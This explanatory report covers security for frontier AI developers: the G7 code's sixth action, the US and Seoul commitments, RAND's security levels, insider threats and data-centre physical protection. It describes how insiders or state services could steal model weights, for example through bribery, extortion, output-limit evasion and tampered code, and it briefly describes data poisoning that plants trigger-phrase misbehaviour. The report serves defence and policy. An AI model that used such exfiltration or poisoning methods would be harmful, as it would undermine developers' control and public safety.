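# Insider-Threat Safeguards and Physical Security for Frontier AI Developers

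## What the G7 principle asks AI developers to protect

Physical security protects buildings, machines and people against intrusion, theft and sabotage. Insider-threat safeguards protect an organisation against misuse by people with authorised access, such as employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Banks, weapons laboratories and chip makers have long used both. In 2023, the G7 leaders made both a matter of international policy for frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level) by including them in a code of conduct.

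Much of what these companies have to guard is in one set of files, the model weights. These are a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, although the training may have taken months on tens of thousands of chips. Anyone with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards against misuse by retraining the model slightly.

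### The wording of the sixth action

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. On 30 October 2023 they issued two documents of eleven points each. The shorter is the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The longer is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which restates the principles as actions and explains most of them more fully.

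Point six has the same heading in the principles and the code: "Invest in and implement robust security controls, including physical security ...". The principles add one sentence of explanation, while the code adds three paragraphs that contain most of the practical content.

The principle's first paragraph lists four things to secure: model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. "Algorithms" is the least precise term. A developer's methods exist partly as code, which the company can restrict access to, and partly as algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI systems better, which is also found in documents and in people's heads. Servers are the only item on the list that someone could physically remove or damage. The G7 introduced the list with "may include", so the items are examples, and a developer that neglected its datasets would not clearly have departed from the code.

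The same paragraph lists operational security and "appropriate cyber/physical access controls" as means of protection. Operational security is the practice of keeping useful details from an adversary, such as which engineers can access the weights and where the machines are located. Access controls determine who may enter a room or open a file. They involve authentication, which verifies that people are who they claim to be, and authorisation, which determines what they may then do. Security engineers usually try to follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it.

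In the second paragraph, the G7 asks developers to assess their cybersecurity risks and adopt policies and technical solutions to match. Developers should also store and use model weights only in a suitably secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access". Unauthorised access can occur without a release, as when an employee opens the weights without permission but no copy leaves the company. The G7 also asks developers to manage vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and to review their security measures regularly. Managing vulnerabilities means keeping track of one's systems, searching them for flaws, ranking and repairing those flaws, and checking the repairs. Many companies also hire a red team, testers who attack a system as a real adversary would.

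Under the third paragraph, developers should set up a "robust insider threat detection program", for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased weights. They should protect the weights as well as they protect their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. This standard is relative, so a company careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still meet it. To security professionals, detection is also only part of an insider-threat programme, which combines vetting, access limits, monitoring and investigation.

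The principle's heading names physical security, but the text below mentions it only in part of a phrase about access controls. The G7 gave no guidance on guards, visitors, cameras, inspecting delivered hardware or disposing of old drives. It also did not specify how capable an attacker a developer should be able to withstand. RAND, an American research institute, later addressed that gap with a scale of five security levels. The principle relies mostly on the words "appropriate" and "adequate", and each company decides for itself what they require.

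### Who endorsed it, and what endorsement means

The code is voluntary guidance for universities and public bodies as well as companies, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. In a statement the same day, the G7 leaders (2023) called on developers to commit to applying it and promised to review and update both documents. They meant the code partly as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments worked out more lasting or more detailed rules. A developer that wants to show its compliance can file a public report with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that runs the reporting scheme.

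Many governments support the process, but only loosely. As of August 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists 69 countries and the European Union in a Friends Group whose members back the "spirit" of the process. China is not among them. A parallel list of partner organisations, dated November 2026, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but neither Meta nor xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Partners undertake to support the Friends Group's work and to encourage developers to report, so joining is weak evidence that a company has carried out action six.

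The code's wording has lasted: digital ministers of the G7 (2026), meeting in Paris in May, praised a revised version of the reporting scheme but announced no new text of the code. On 9 November 2026, six heads of state and government and a group of companies that included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI described the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork for further cooperation, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). CAIDP had welcomed the process but argued in June 2025 that voluntary commitments cannot give the legal clarity that protecting human rights requires, and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

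### The White House and Seoul commitments

Much of the language on insiders came from voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the US government in July 2023. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". The same document contains a promise to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies made the same pledge in September 2023.

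Concern about foreign espionage was part of the background. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites warnings by Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had already briefed the companies on cybersecurity.

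Three months later the G7 adopted the American clause on insider-threat detection almost unchanged, including the comparison with trade secrets. The leaders added physical security, algorithms, servers, datasets and the whole AI lifecycle. They also softened the language on access to the weights. The American companies had promised to limit access to "those whose job function requires it", which is the principle of least privilege, but the G7 wrote only of "limited access".

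The American pledge also applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the existing frontier, so OpenAI's promise to guard weights did not cover those of GPT-4, its best released model at the time.

The British and South Korean governments announced further commitments from AI companies at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The commitments repeat the American phrase about unreleased weights and again omit physical security. Unlike the G7 code, they commit each company to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and to include security controls for unreleased weights among its means of staying below them. In the extreme case, a company would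 not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard sufficed, so a security failure could, on paper, stop a model.

| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Pledge by seven companies, later fifteen | Guidance that governments issued | Pledge by sixteen companies |
| Assets | Proprietary and unreleased weights | Weights, algorithms, servers, datasets | Proprietary and unreleased weights |
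| Physical security | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Insider threats | Present | Present | Present |
| Models in scope | Stronger than any released by July 2023 | "The most advanced AI systems" | Those matching or exceeding the most advanced |

None of the documents defines "unreleased". On the natural reading, a model's weights remain unreleased as long as the company doesn't let anyone download them, even if it sells access to the model for years. The G7 used the word only in its example about insiders. It left the word out of its sentence on secure storage, so that sentence, read literally, covers all weights of advanced systems. A developer that publishes its weights would have no reason to keep them secret afterward, but it still has unpublished models, training code and customer data to protect.

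### What is at risk at each stage

The G7 described the lifecycle as design, development, deployment and use. A finer division shows more of the security problem. A developer collects data, trains a model on it, evaluates the result, deploys it and eventually retires it. At every stage an attacker might want to steal, tamper or disrupt. Theft means taking a copy, so the owner still has the original and may never notice. The step of moving protected data out of the systems where it belongs is called exfiltration. Tampering means changing something so that it no longer works as its owner believes. Disruption means making something unavailable, for example by cutting power to a building or deleting files.

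During data collection, the developer gathers and filters text, code, images and recordings, and pays people to write or grade examples. Its own engineers handle the data, as do suppliers and workers at labelling firms whom the developer may never have met. Theft can expose personal information or examples that were expensive to produce. In an attack known as data poisoning, someone adds examples that may teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Such tampering is harder to detect than theft because nobody can read through billions of documents to find the added examples.

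Training brings a developer's most valuable assets together in one place. The software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run, and each of these checkpoints is a working or partly working model. Researchers and infrastructure engineers often have access to the checkpoints and the training code. Data centre technicians, who often work for another company, have physical access to the machines. A thief might take the weights, or only the methods, which would help a rival train its own models. A saboteur could alter the training code or damage the cooling system, delaying the developer by weeks.

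During evaluation, testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They may use a version of the model without the usual refusals, and leaking that version can be worse than leaking the finished product. Outside evaluators and government institutes may also have access. The test questions and results are worth protecting too, because a model trained on leaked questions will get misleading scores, and an employee who falsified a result could cause a dangerous model to be released.

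Deployment puts copies of the weights on many servers, often in buildings that a cloud company owns and in more than one country, and the staff of both companies keep them running. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, protects the weights in storage and in transit between sites. Ordinary servers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the machine's operator might then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses hardware meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted in memory during processing. Deployment also puts customers' conversations at risk, since support staff may be able to see some of them. A person who can change the live system could switch off its safeguards for every user, and an outage would stop work at every business that depends on the model.

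Model retirement gets the least attention, and the G7's four stages do not include it. After a model stops serving customers, working copies of its weights remain in backups and on drives awaiting disposal, where storage administrators and waste contractors can reach them. If the developer kept the weights secret because the model could help with weapons or hacking, that reason may still apply years after retirement. Careless deletion also does harm, because investigators may later need the old model to find out what went wrong.

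### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

Most of the people in these examples are allowed to be where they are, which makes insiders hard to defend against. The malicious insider abuses access on purpose, whether for money, for a new employer, out of conviction or because of a grievance. The coerced insider acts under pressure, perhaps because a foreign intelligence service has threatened relatives or discovered a debt. The careless insider means no harm but copies files to a personal laptop, holds a door open for a stranger or types a password into a false login page. In that last case, an outsider gains the insider's access, and the outsider's activity looks like an employee's in the company's records.

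A single measure rarely deals with careless, malicious and coerced insiders alike. Training staff reduces carelessness but does little to stop a determined thief. Someone under threat needs a confidential way to ask for help before giving in, and a company that punishes every admission will not hear about the threat. Logs, the automatic records of who opened or changed what, can expose a malicious insider, but often only after the insider has taken a copy, and only if the insider cannot edit them. Two-person control, the rule that a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action, works before the copy is taken. It stops a lone thief, gives a coerced employee a truthful reason for being unable to comply, and gives a second person the chance to catch an honest mistake. It also slows everyone down, and it fails when approvers click yes out of habit.

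## RAND's five security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five grades of attacker, five matching security levels, and a list of measures for each level. The G7 code has no such scale. People who assess AI companies are referring to RAND's levels when they place a developer at "SL2" or "SL3". Sella Nevo led the work, with four colleagues at RAND and one at Pattern Labs, an AI security firm.

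The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left out sabotage, poisoned training data, outages and the theft of source code, so a company could reach a high level and still be open to much of what can go wrong across a model's lifecycle. RAND chose this narrow scope partly because weights combine everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief could run a stolen model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). Weights are also easier to guard than design ideas. An engineer can remember a model's architecture after leaving the building, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and few jobs require anyone to read all of them.

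RAND published the levels as a benchmark in 2024. Its revision that June expanded the appendix on attacks but did not change the levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since adapted the approach to algorithmic know-how, and security specialists are working on a fuller standard for SL5.

### Thirty-two interviews and 38 ways to steal a model

RAND's main evidence came from interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and another four had worked at such companies. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Only two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance and reports of real attacks.

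*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to reach the weights or get closer to them. It includes a vector if someone had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

RAND sorted the vectors into nine categories, four of which are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. One category is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. Another covers unusual routes into data and networks, such as tapping a cable or picking up a machine's electrical emissions. Supply chain attacks go through the companies that provide hardware, software or services. The last two categories,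 unauthorised physical access and human intelligence, contain 12 of the 38 vectors, ranging from a USB stick left in a car park to blackmail and the military seizure of a building.

Most of these kinds of attack have already been carried out. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. Robbers overpowered the guard at a data centre in Chicago and took servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND expects that states can do more than such cases suggest, because several of its national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

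RAND described attackers by the resources behind a single operation, which it calls operational capacity.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
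| OC4 | Leading state services on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

Insiders do not fit well in this table. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already has a badge and a password. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

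The experts then estimated how likely each grade of attacker would be to succeed with each attack, and RAND converted their estimates into scores from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (above 80 per cent). The assumed target was an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counted as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if the thief needed other attacks to obtain them. Each score applies to a single operation, so an attacker who tries repeatedly has a better chance than the score indicates. Five independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about two times in three.

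| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND first placed the measures against each attack in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 4 for OC3 attackers, so insider-threat programmes first appear at SL3.

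The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weak attackers. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, so that warning deserves more confidence than any single score for bribery or extortion.

### SL1 and SL2: good practice that trusts the staff

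A hypothetical case helps show how the levels differ. Suppose an engineer maintains the software that loads a model's weights onto servers, and a foreign intelligence service pays the engineer to copy them. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and adapt the story to the target, so an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear that the copy will help slow it down. The recruiter may also begin with a small favour and later extort the engineer by threatening to expose it. RAND did not work through such a case, but its lists of measures can be applied to one.

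A developer at SL1 should be able to stop amateurs (OC1), including people who try the same attack on thousands of targets. It can buy or switch on most of the measures it needs. The developer encrypts its weights, installs updates within about two weeks and requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a text message. It keeps most copies of the weights with a cloud provider whose data centres have guards. Staff get access according to a few broad roles, and the security team may be one person.

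At SL1, a company gives new staff some training but relies largely on trust to protect against insiders. The bribed engineer can open the weights, copy them to a portable drive and go home. A log records which account opened the file and when, so investigators could trace the theft if they had a reason to look. RAND's bribery scores, which apply to a company at this level, put a state service's chance of success at 60 to 80 per cent for a standard operation and more than 80 per cent for a top-priority one.

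SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for an easy target (OC2). The company keeps weights only on servers and stores the encryption keys in a separate management system. Staff who touch the weights must confirm their identity with a physical security key, and again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. Software either blocks stray copies on the internal network or regularly searches for them. Offices have cameras, alarms and guards, and data centres log their visitors. Outside testers try to break into the system before the company considers it secure.

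RAND's experts largely agreed on the security measures listed for SL1 and SL2, and many thought that companies in and beyond AI already had much of this in place by 2024. SL2 does little to stop an engineer with a valid security key and a legitimate reason to open the weights from stealing them. A search might find a copy left on an internal server. The log is harder to evade because nobody can edit it, and knowing that may deter the engineer. But SL2 does not require monitoring for large transfers out of the company, so the weights could be abroad before anyone reads the log. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model but called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

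### SL3: nobody can simply copy the file

SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3). Its central measure is to bar even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three ways to arrange this. The company can approve a small set of functions, such as sending text in and getting text out. It can let researchers run any code but limit how much data comes back. Or it can have people who need full freedom work in a room where the computers have no outside connection and no electronic devices may enter or leave.

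RAND also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 can have output-limited access, up to 50 can have access in the isolated room, and up to 20 can make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no outside supplier has access to the weights. Some of the experts thought weights could be secure only if a few dozen people or fewer had access to them. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

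The insider-threat programme also starts at this level. The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, and trains them to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, though in most cases there was no such warning.

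Anyone walking in from a public space has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the servers. Guards search the premises for intruders about every hour and for hidden devices about every month. An outside red team tests the buildings' security and also attacks the network with an employee's credentials, which closely resembles the bribed engineer's theft.

The engineer can no longer copy the file. Under RAND's example quota of one gigabyte of output a month, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 167 years. That figure overstates the protection, because a thief can shrink each weight to four bits, or take only part of a model, and still have something useful. RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which cuts the time to about 17 years. At that smaller size, fifty people using their full quotas together could steal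 the model in four months.

RAND's example figures are not quite consistent. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but 50 full quotas would add up to 30 per cent of a two-terabyte model. A company that copied the figures without checking this would have a much weaker limit than it thought.

The engineer's best remaining chance of stealing the weights is to weaken the software that guards them. A harmless-looking function that returns one weight on request would be enough, because a thief could run it repeatedly until the copy was complete. A second person has to approve that change, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit that person or take over their computer. It could also supply hacking tools that the engineer would never have alone. The engineer counts as an OC3 threat, but the service belongs in OC4 or OC5, so SL3 protects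 better against the engineer acting alone than against the service.

Much of SL3 was feasible in 2024. RAND (2024) listed eight urgent priorities, including insider-threat programmes, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces and realistic outside red teams. It thought a company that prioritised these measures could put most of them in place within about a year, but said that frontier developers had not yet done so comprehensively.

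### SL4: limits in the hardware

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services (OC4). The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND assumes these attackers have many zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor, so a company at SL4 stops relying on software or general-purpose machines at the most critical points.

At this level, the developer stores the weights on machines physically separate from all others and uses cables or other hardware that can carry only a set amount of data. It also runs the model with confidential computing, which the experts strongly agreed was valuable, although the versions for AI chips were not ready for heavy use in mid-2024 and did not protect against physical tampering. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the machines. Guards and electronic systems cover every entrance, so that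 even two people together cannot get in without further approval.

Staff requirements are also stricter. People with direct access to the weights go through a programme like the US military's for people who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have experience of state-level attacks. Changes to the code around the weights take effect only after at least 24 hours, which gives more people a chance to notice something odd. The company also vets its investors, since a hostile one could use its influence to obtain access.

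The limit on outgoing data is now the engineer's main obstacle. RAND suggests capping the data sent over all connections each year at 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. Even using the whole allowance, a thief would need 20 years to send a full copy and two years to send one compressed to a tenth of the size. The 24-hour delay gives colleagues time to catch a malicious change to the code, and guards would stop the engineer from entering with a drive. A slow leak of part of the model could still succeed. A group that included the engineer and the people who approve access could also succeed, as could an intelligence service that had tampered with the hardware before delivery.

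The cable's limit of 100 gigabytes a year also restricts legitimate use. It allows about three kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of text. RAND's protected area can be anything from one device to a whole data centre. That rate might be enough for a single device, but not for a data centre serving paying customers. RAND wanted more research before anyone set the threshold, and its experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

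RAND gave no date for reaching SL4. It did doubt that a company could do so with standard cloud service.

### SL5: isolation, supervision and armed guards

RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). At this level, the company keeps training and most research on a network with no outside connection. Several people must review any data that leaves the network, and the discs used to carry it must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. To serve customers, the company would put the weights in a sealed, tamper-resistant device that can run or adjust the model but cannot output the weights. Banks and internet authorities protect their most important encryption keys in a similar way. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

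At SL5, armed guards protect the site, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, hidden devices and swapped cables. Nobody works with the system alone, however senior they are. At lower levels, developers ask employees to report attempts to coerce them. At SL5, they also give people with sensitive access personal protection and counterintelligence support, to make it harder for a foreign service to threaten them.

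The engineer would now always work beside a trusted colleague, in a place where no portable device can hold the model and no cable leads outside, or would use a device from which the model cannot be extracted. A foreign intelligence service would need to recruit several people, including some who review transfers, or compromise the hardware long before delivery. Isolation also tends to fail in small ways. One expert told RAND that automated tests on isolated classified networks found unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year, and an attacker could wait for such a lapse. A company's own executives could also approve access under pressure or for money. RAND warned that protecting models will be much harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

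SL5 was not possible in 2024. RAND thought its critical measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. In a later proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo judged that the United States was still years away from SL5. No existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states, and full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the government to start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and to develop the tools before anyone decides which models need them.

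### Objections to the scale

No one certifies that a developer meets SL3. RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and called the 2026 extension "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". RAND compiled the lists by consulting experts and did not test whether companies that follow them suffer fewer thefts. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

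The lists are still useful for finding gaps. Strong defences in one area do not make up for weak ones in another, so a company with excellent encryption but no insider-threat programme has a visible gap whatever level it claims. But two competent assessors could place the same company at different levels, and a company that assesses itself has a reason to choose the higher one.

Security levels can also encourage people to confuse security with obedience to a policy. A company might enforce every rule perfectly when one of the rules is wrong. If the security team has mistakenly approved a function that lets a thief rebuild the weights piece by piece, a bribed engineer can take the model without breaking any rules, and the logs will look normal. RAND recommends that developers have people continually attack the system using insiders' credentials, and that they build independent layers of defence,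 each of which should hold if all the others fail. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. These measures reduce the problem, but testers find only the flaws they think to look for, and RAND assumes that capable states have methods nobody else knows about.

A more basic doubt concerns models that customers reach over the internet, which RAND concedes nobody can currently protect from the most capable attackers. Sceptics say that if a major power made stealing one model's weights a top national priority, no company could keep them safe for years while using them every day. RAND's definition of SL5 allows for that possibility, since it only requires stopping most such operations. But few operations get that kind of backing. A defence that forces a state to spend a billion dollars and risk exposure will protect most models, because most are not worth that expense and risk.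 For a model that is worth it, the safest choice until the sealed devices exist is to keep it off the internet, which means giving up revenue from outside customers.

### Whether the weights are worth protecting

These measures cost money and slow research. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need to read the full weights, and RAND acknowledges that these tools satisfy none of its SL3 options. At SL4, the security team can veto product decisions, and the company has to prioritize preventing leaks over speed.

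Critics doubt that the protection is worth this much. In late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights trail the leading closed models by only some months, so stealing a closed model's weights gives a thief only a brief lead. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, without stealing any weights. Guards and locked rooms can't prevent this because the company sells those answers to its customers.

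Distillation is less useful to a copier than theft, however, because it produces only an imitation and the copier still has to pay for training. The developer can also monitor and limit queries and close suspicious accounts, which RAND asks companies to do from SL3 upwards. A thief with the weights has the exact model and can run it where the developer cannot see or stop its use. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, but regards AI-specific defences as less reliable than most of the others. If those defences fail, the critics have a stronger case, at least for models already on sale.

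The value of a few months depends on what the model can do. They hardly matter for a slightly better writing assistant, but if a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders may need those months to repair them. The lag of open models behind released products is also a poor guide to their lag behind a model that a company has kept back, since that model may be well ahead of anything the public can use.

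RAND listed considerations for choosing a model's security level, including how dangerous the model is and whether people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere, but did not say which models need which level. Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security without outside pressure, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fall behind competitors if they alone pay for strong security. This is a good argument for such pressure if a theft would do great harm, but the argument does not show that it would.

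The critics' case is strongest against paying for SL5 to protect an ordinary product that open models will match within the year. It is much weaker against SL3 for an unreleased model, because about a year's work on access limits and staff screening could stop a single bribed employee from stealing the weights.

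## Physical protection of data centres and chips

Frontier developers train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Password rules cannot stop a person standing next to a server from removing a drive, attaching a device to a circuit board or cutting a cable. According to *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale for companies that build and operate American sites, data centres attract foreign adversaries because they hold concentrated sensitive data and advanced chips, and depend on control systems that an attacker could manipulate.

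### From the fence to the server

Physical security works in layers. Fences and outdoor cameras give guards time to react before an intruder reaches the building, and an intruder who gets past them still has to open the outer doors and then the door of the server hall. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends controlling access with badges, biometric checks such as fingerprints, guards and surveillance. An intruder can use someone else's badge more easily than their fingerprint. Neither check stops tailgating, or following an authorised person through an open door. To prevent this, high-security sites use a mantrap, a small lobby with two doors that never open at the same time.

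Visitors with a good reason to be inside are harder to guard against than intruders. In a hall with tens of thousands of chips, parts fail constantly, and the people who repair servers, pumps and air conditioning often work for outside firms. An escort should stay with each repair worker and understand the work well enough to notice a cable in the wrong place. Staff should record every part that enters or leaves, since a replacement could contain a hidden device and a discarded part could contain data.

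Phones, laptops and USB sticks can carry data out or record what happens inside, so strict sites search bags at the exit and make people leave these devices in lockers. Offices need some of the same precautions, because someone can hide a microphone in a meeting room.

Old drives are easy to overlook, but deleting a file often leaves its contents on the drive. A broken drive may fail to carry out an erase command even though a laboratory could still read it. If the operator encrypted the drive from the start, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable. Careful operators also shred drives on site and check serial numbers against an inventory so that none goes missing before shredding.

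A saboteur may be able to disrupt a data centre from outside the server hall by attacking its cooling or power supply. Densely packed AI chips overheat within minutes if cooling fails, and the pumps and transformers are often outside the most heavily guarded rooms. Their control systems can also be vulnerable to attack over a network. According to WilmerHale, US agencies warn that state-backed hackers are already gaining access to critical infrastructure networks to prepare for later attacks. Operators therefore install spare generators and cooling equipment, and keep the control systems on a separate network.

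The last route needs no entry or connection. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power consumption changes with the calculation it performs. A skilled attacker nearby can sometimes use both to recover secrets such as encryption keys. The usual defences, known by the US government code name TEMPEST, are metal shielding and filtered power supplies. A February 2026 gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that data centre standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified sites.

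General guidance is still at an early stage. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which adapts security work on supercomputers to AI sites, and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Also in July, the Security Industry Association (2026) issued principles for data centres, on which its advisory board is to base more detailed advice on physical security. The European standards body ETSI has set requirements for the computing platforms inside data centres, including their components and interfaces, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

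### The developer's duties and the host's

A developer and its host, the company that owns the servers or the building, usually divide the work in one of two ways, depending on the contract.

| Task | Developer rents servers from a cloud company | Developer puts its own servers in a leased hall |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and outer doors | Cloud company | Owner of the building |
| Power and cooling | Cloud company | Owner of the building |
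| Entry to the server hall | Cloud company | Owner and developer |
| Repairs and disposal of drives | Cloud company | Developer |
| Encryption keys, and who may open the weights | Developer | Developer |
| Choice of site and checks on the host | Developer | Developer |

The cloud company may in turn lease the building from a landlord, in which case the developer also relies on a third company's guards and technicians to protect its weights.

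A developer that relies on a host for physical security still loses control of its model if one of the host's technicians copies the weights, whatever compensation the contract provides. The developer can ask for the right to inspect the site, prompt notice of break-ins, vetting of technicians, and proof that the host destroyed old drives. A small customer may have to accept an auditor's report instead. The report describes the controls during the audit period and cannot show whether escorts have been attentive since then.

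Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is writing building specifications for SL5, RAND's highest security level, because RAND did not write them. The task force is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead it, according to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Participants come from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and government.

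In March 2026, the task force published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. It thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the contents.

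The draft supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That assumption makes severe isolation easier to accept. The public cannot reach any part of the protected network. Thiergart had earlier called it an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

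**Buildings.** The task force borrowed its construction rules from the ones US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret material. All equipment with network access to protected information has to be in a "Red Zone", where the walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that blocks sound and radio signals. The zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every entrance has a mantrap. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance grades may enter unescorted. One of them has to accompany everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, and the company logs everything visitors do. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. When an alarm sounds, someone has to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

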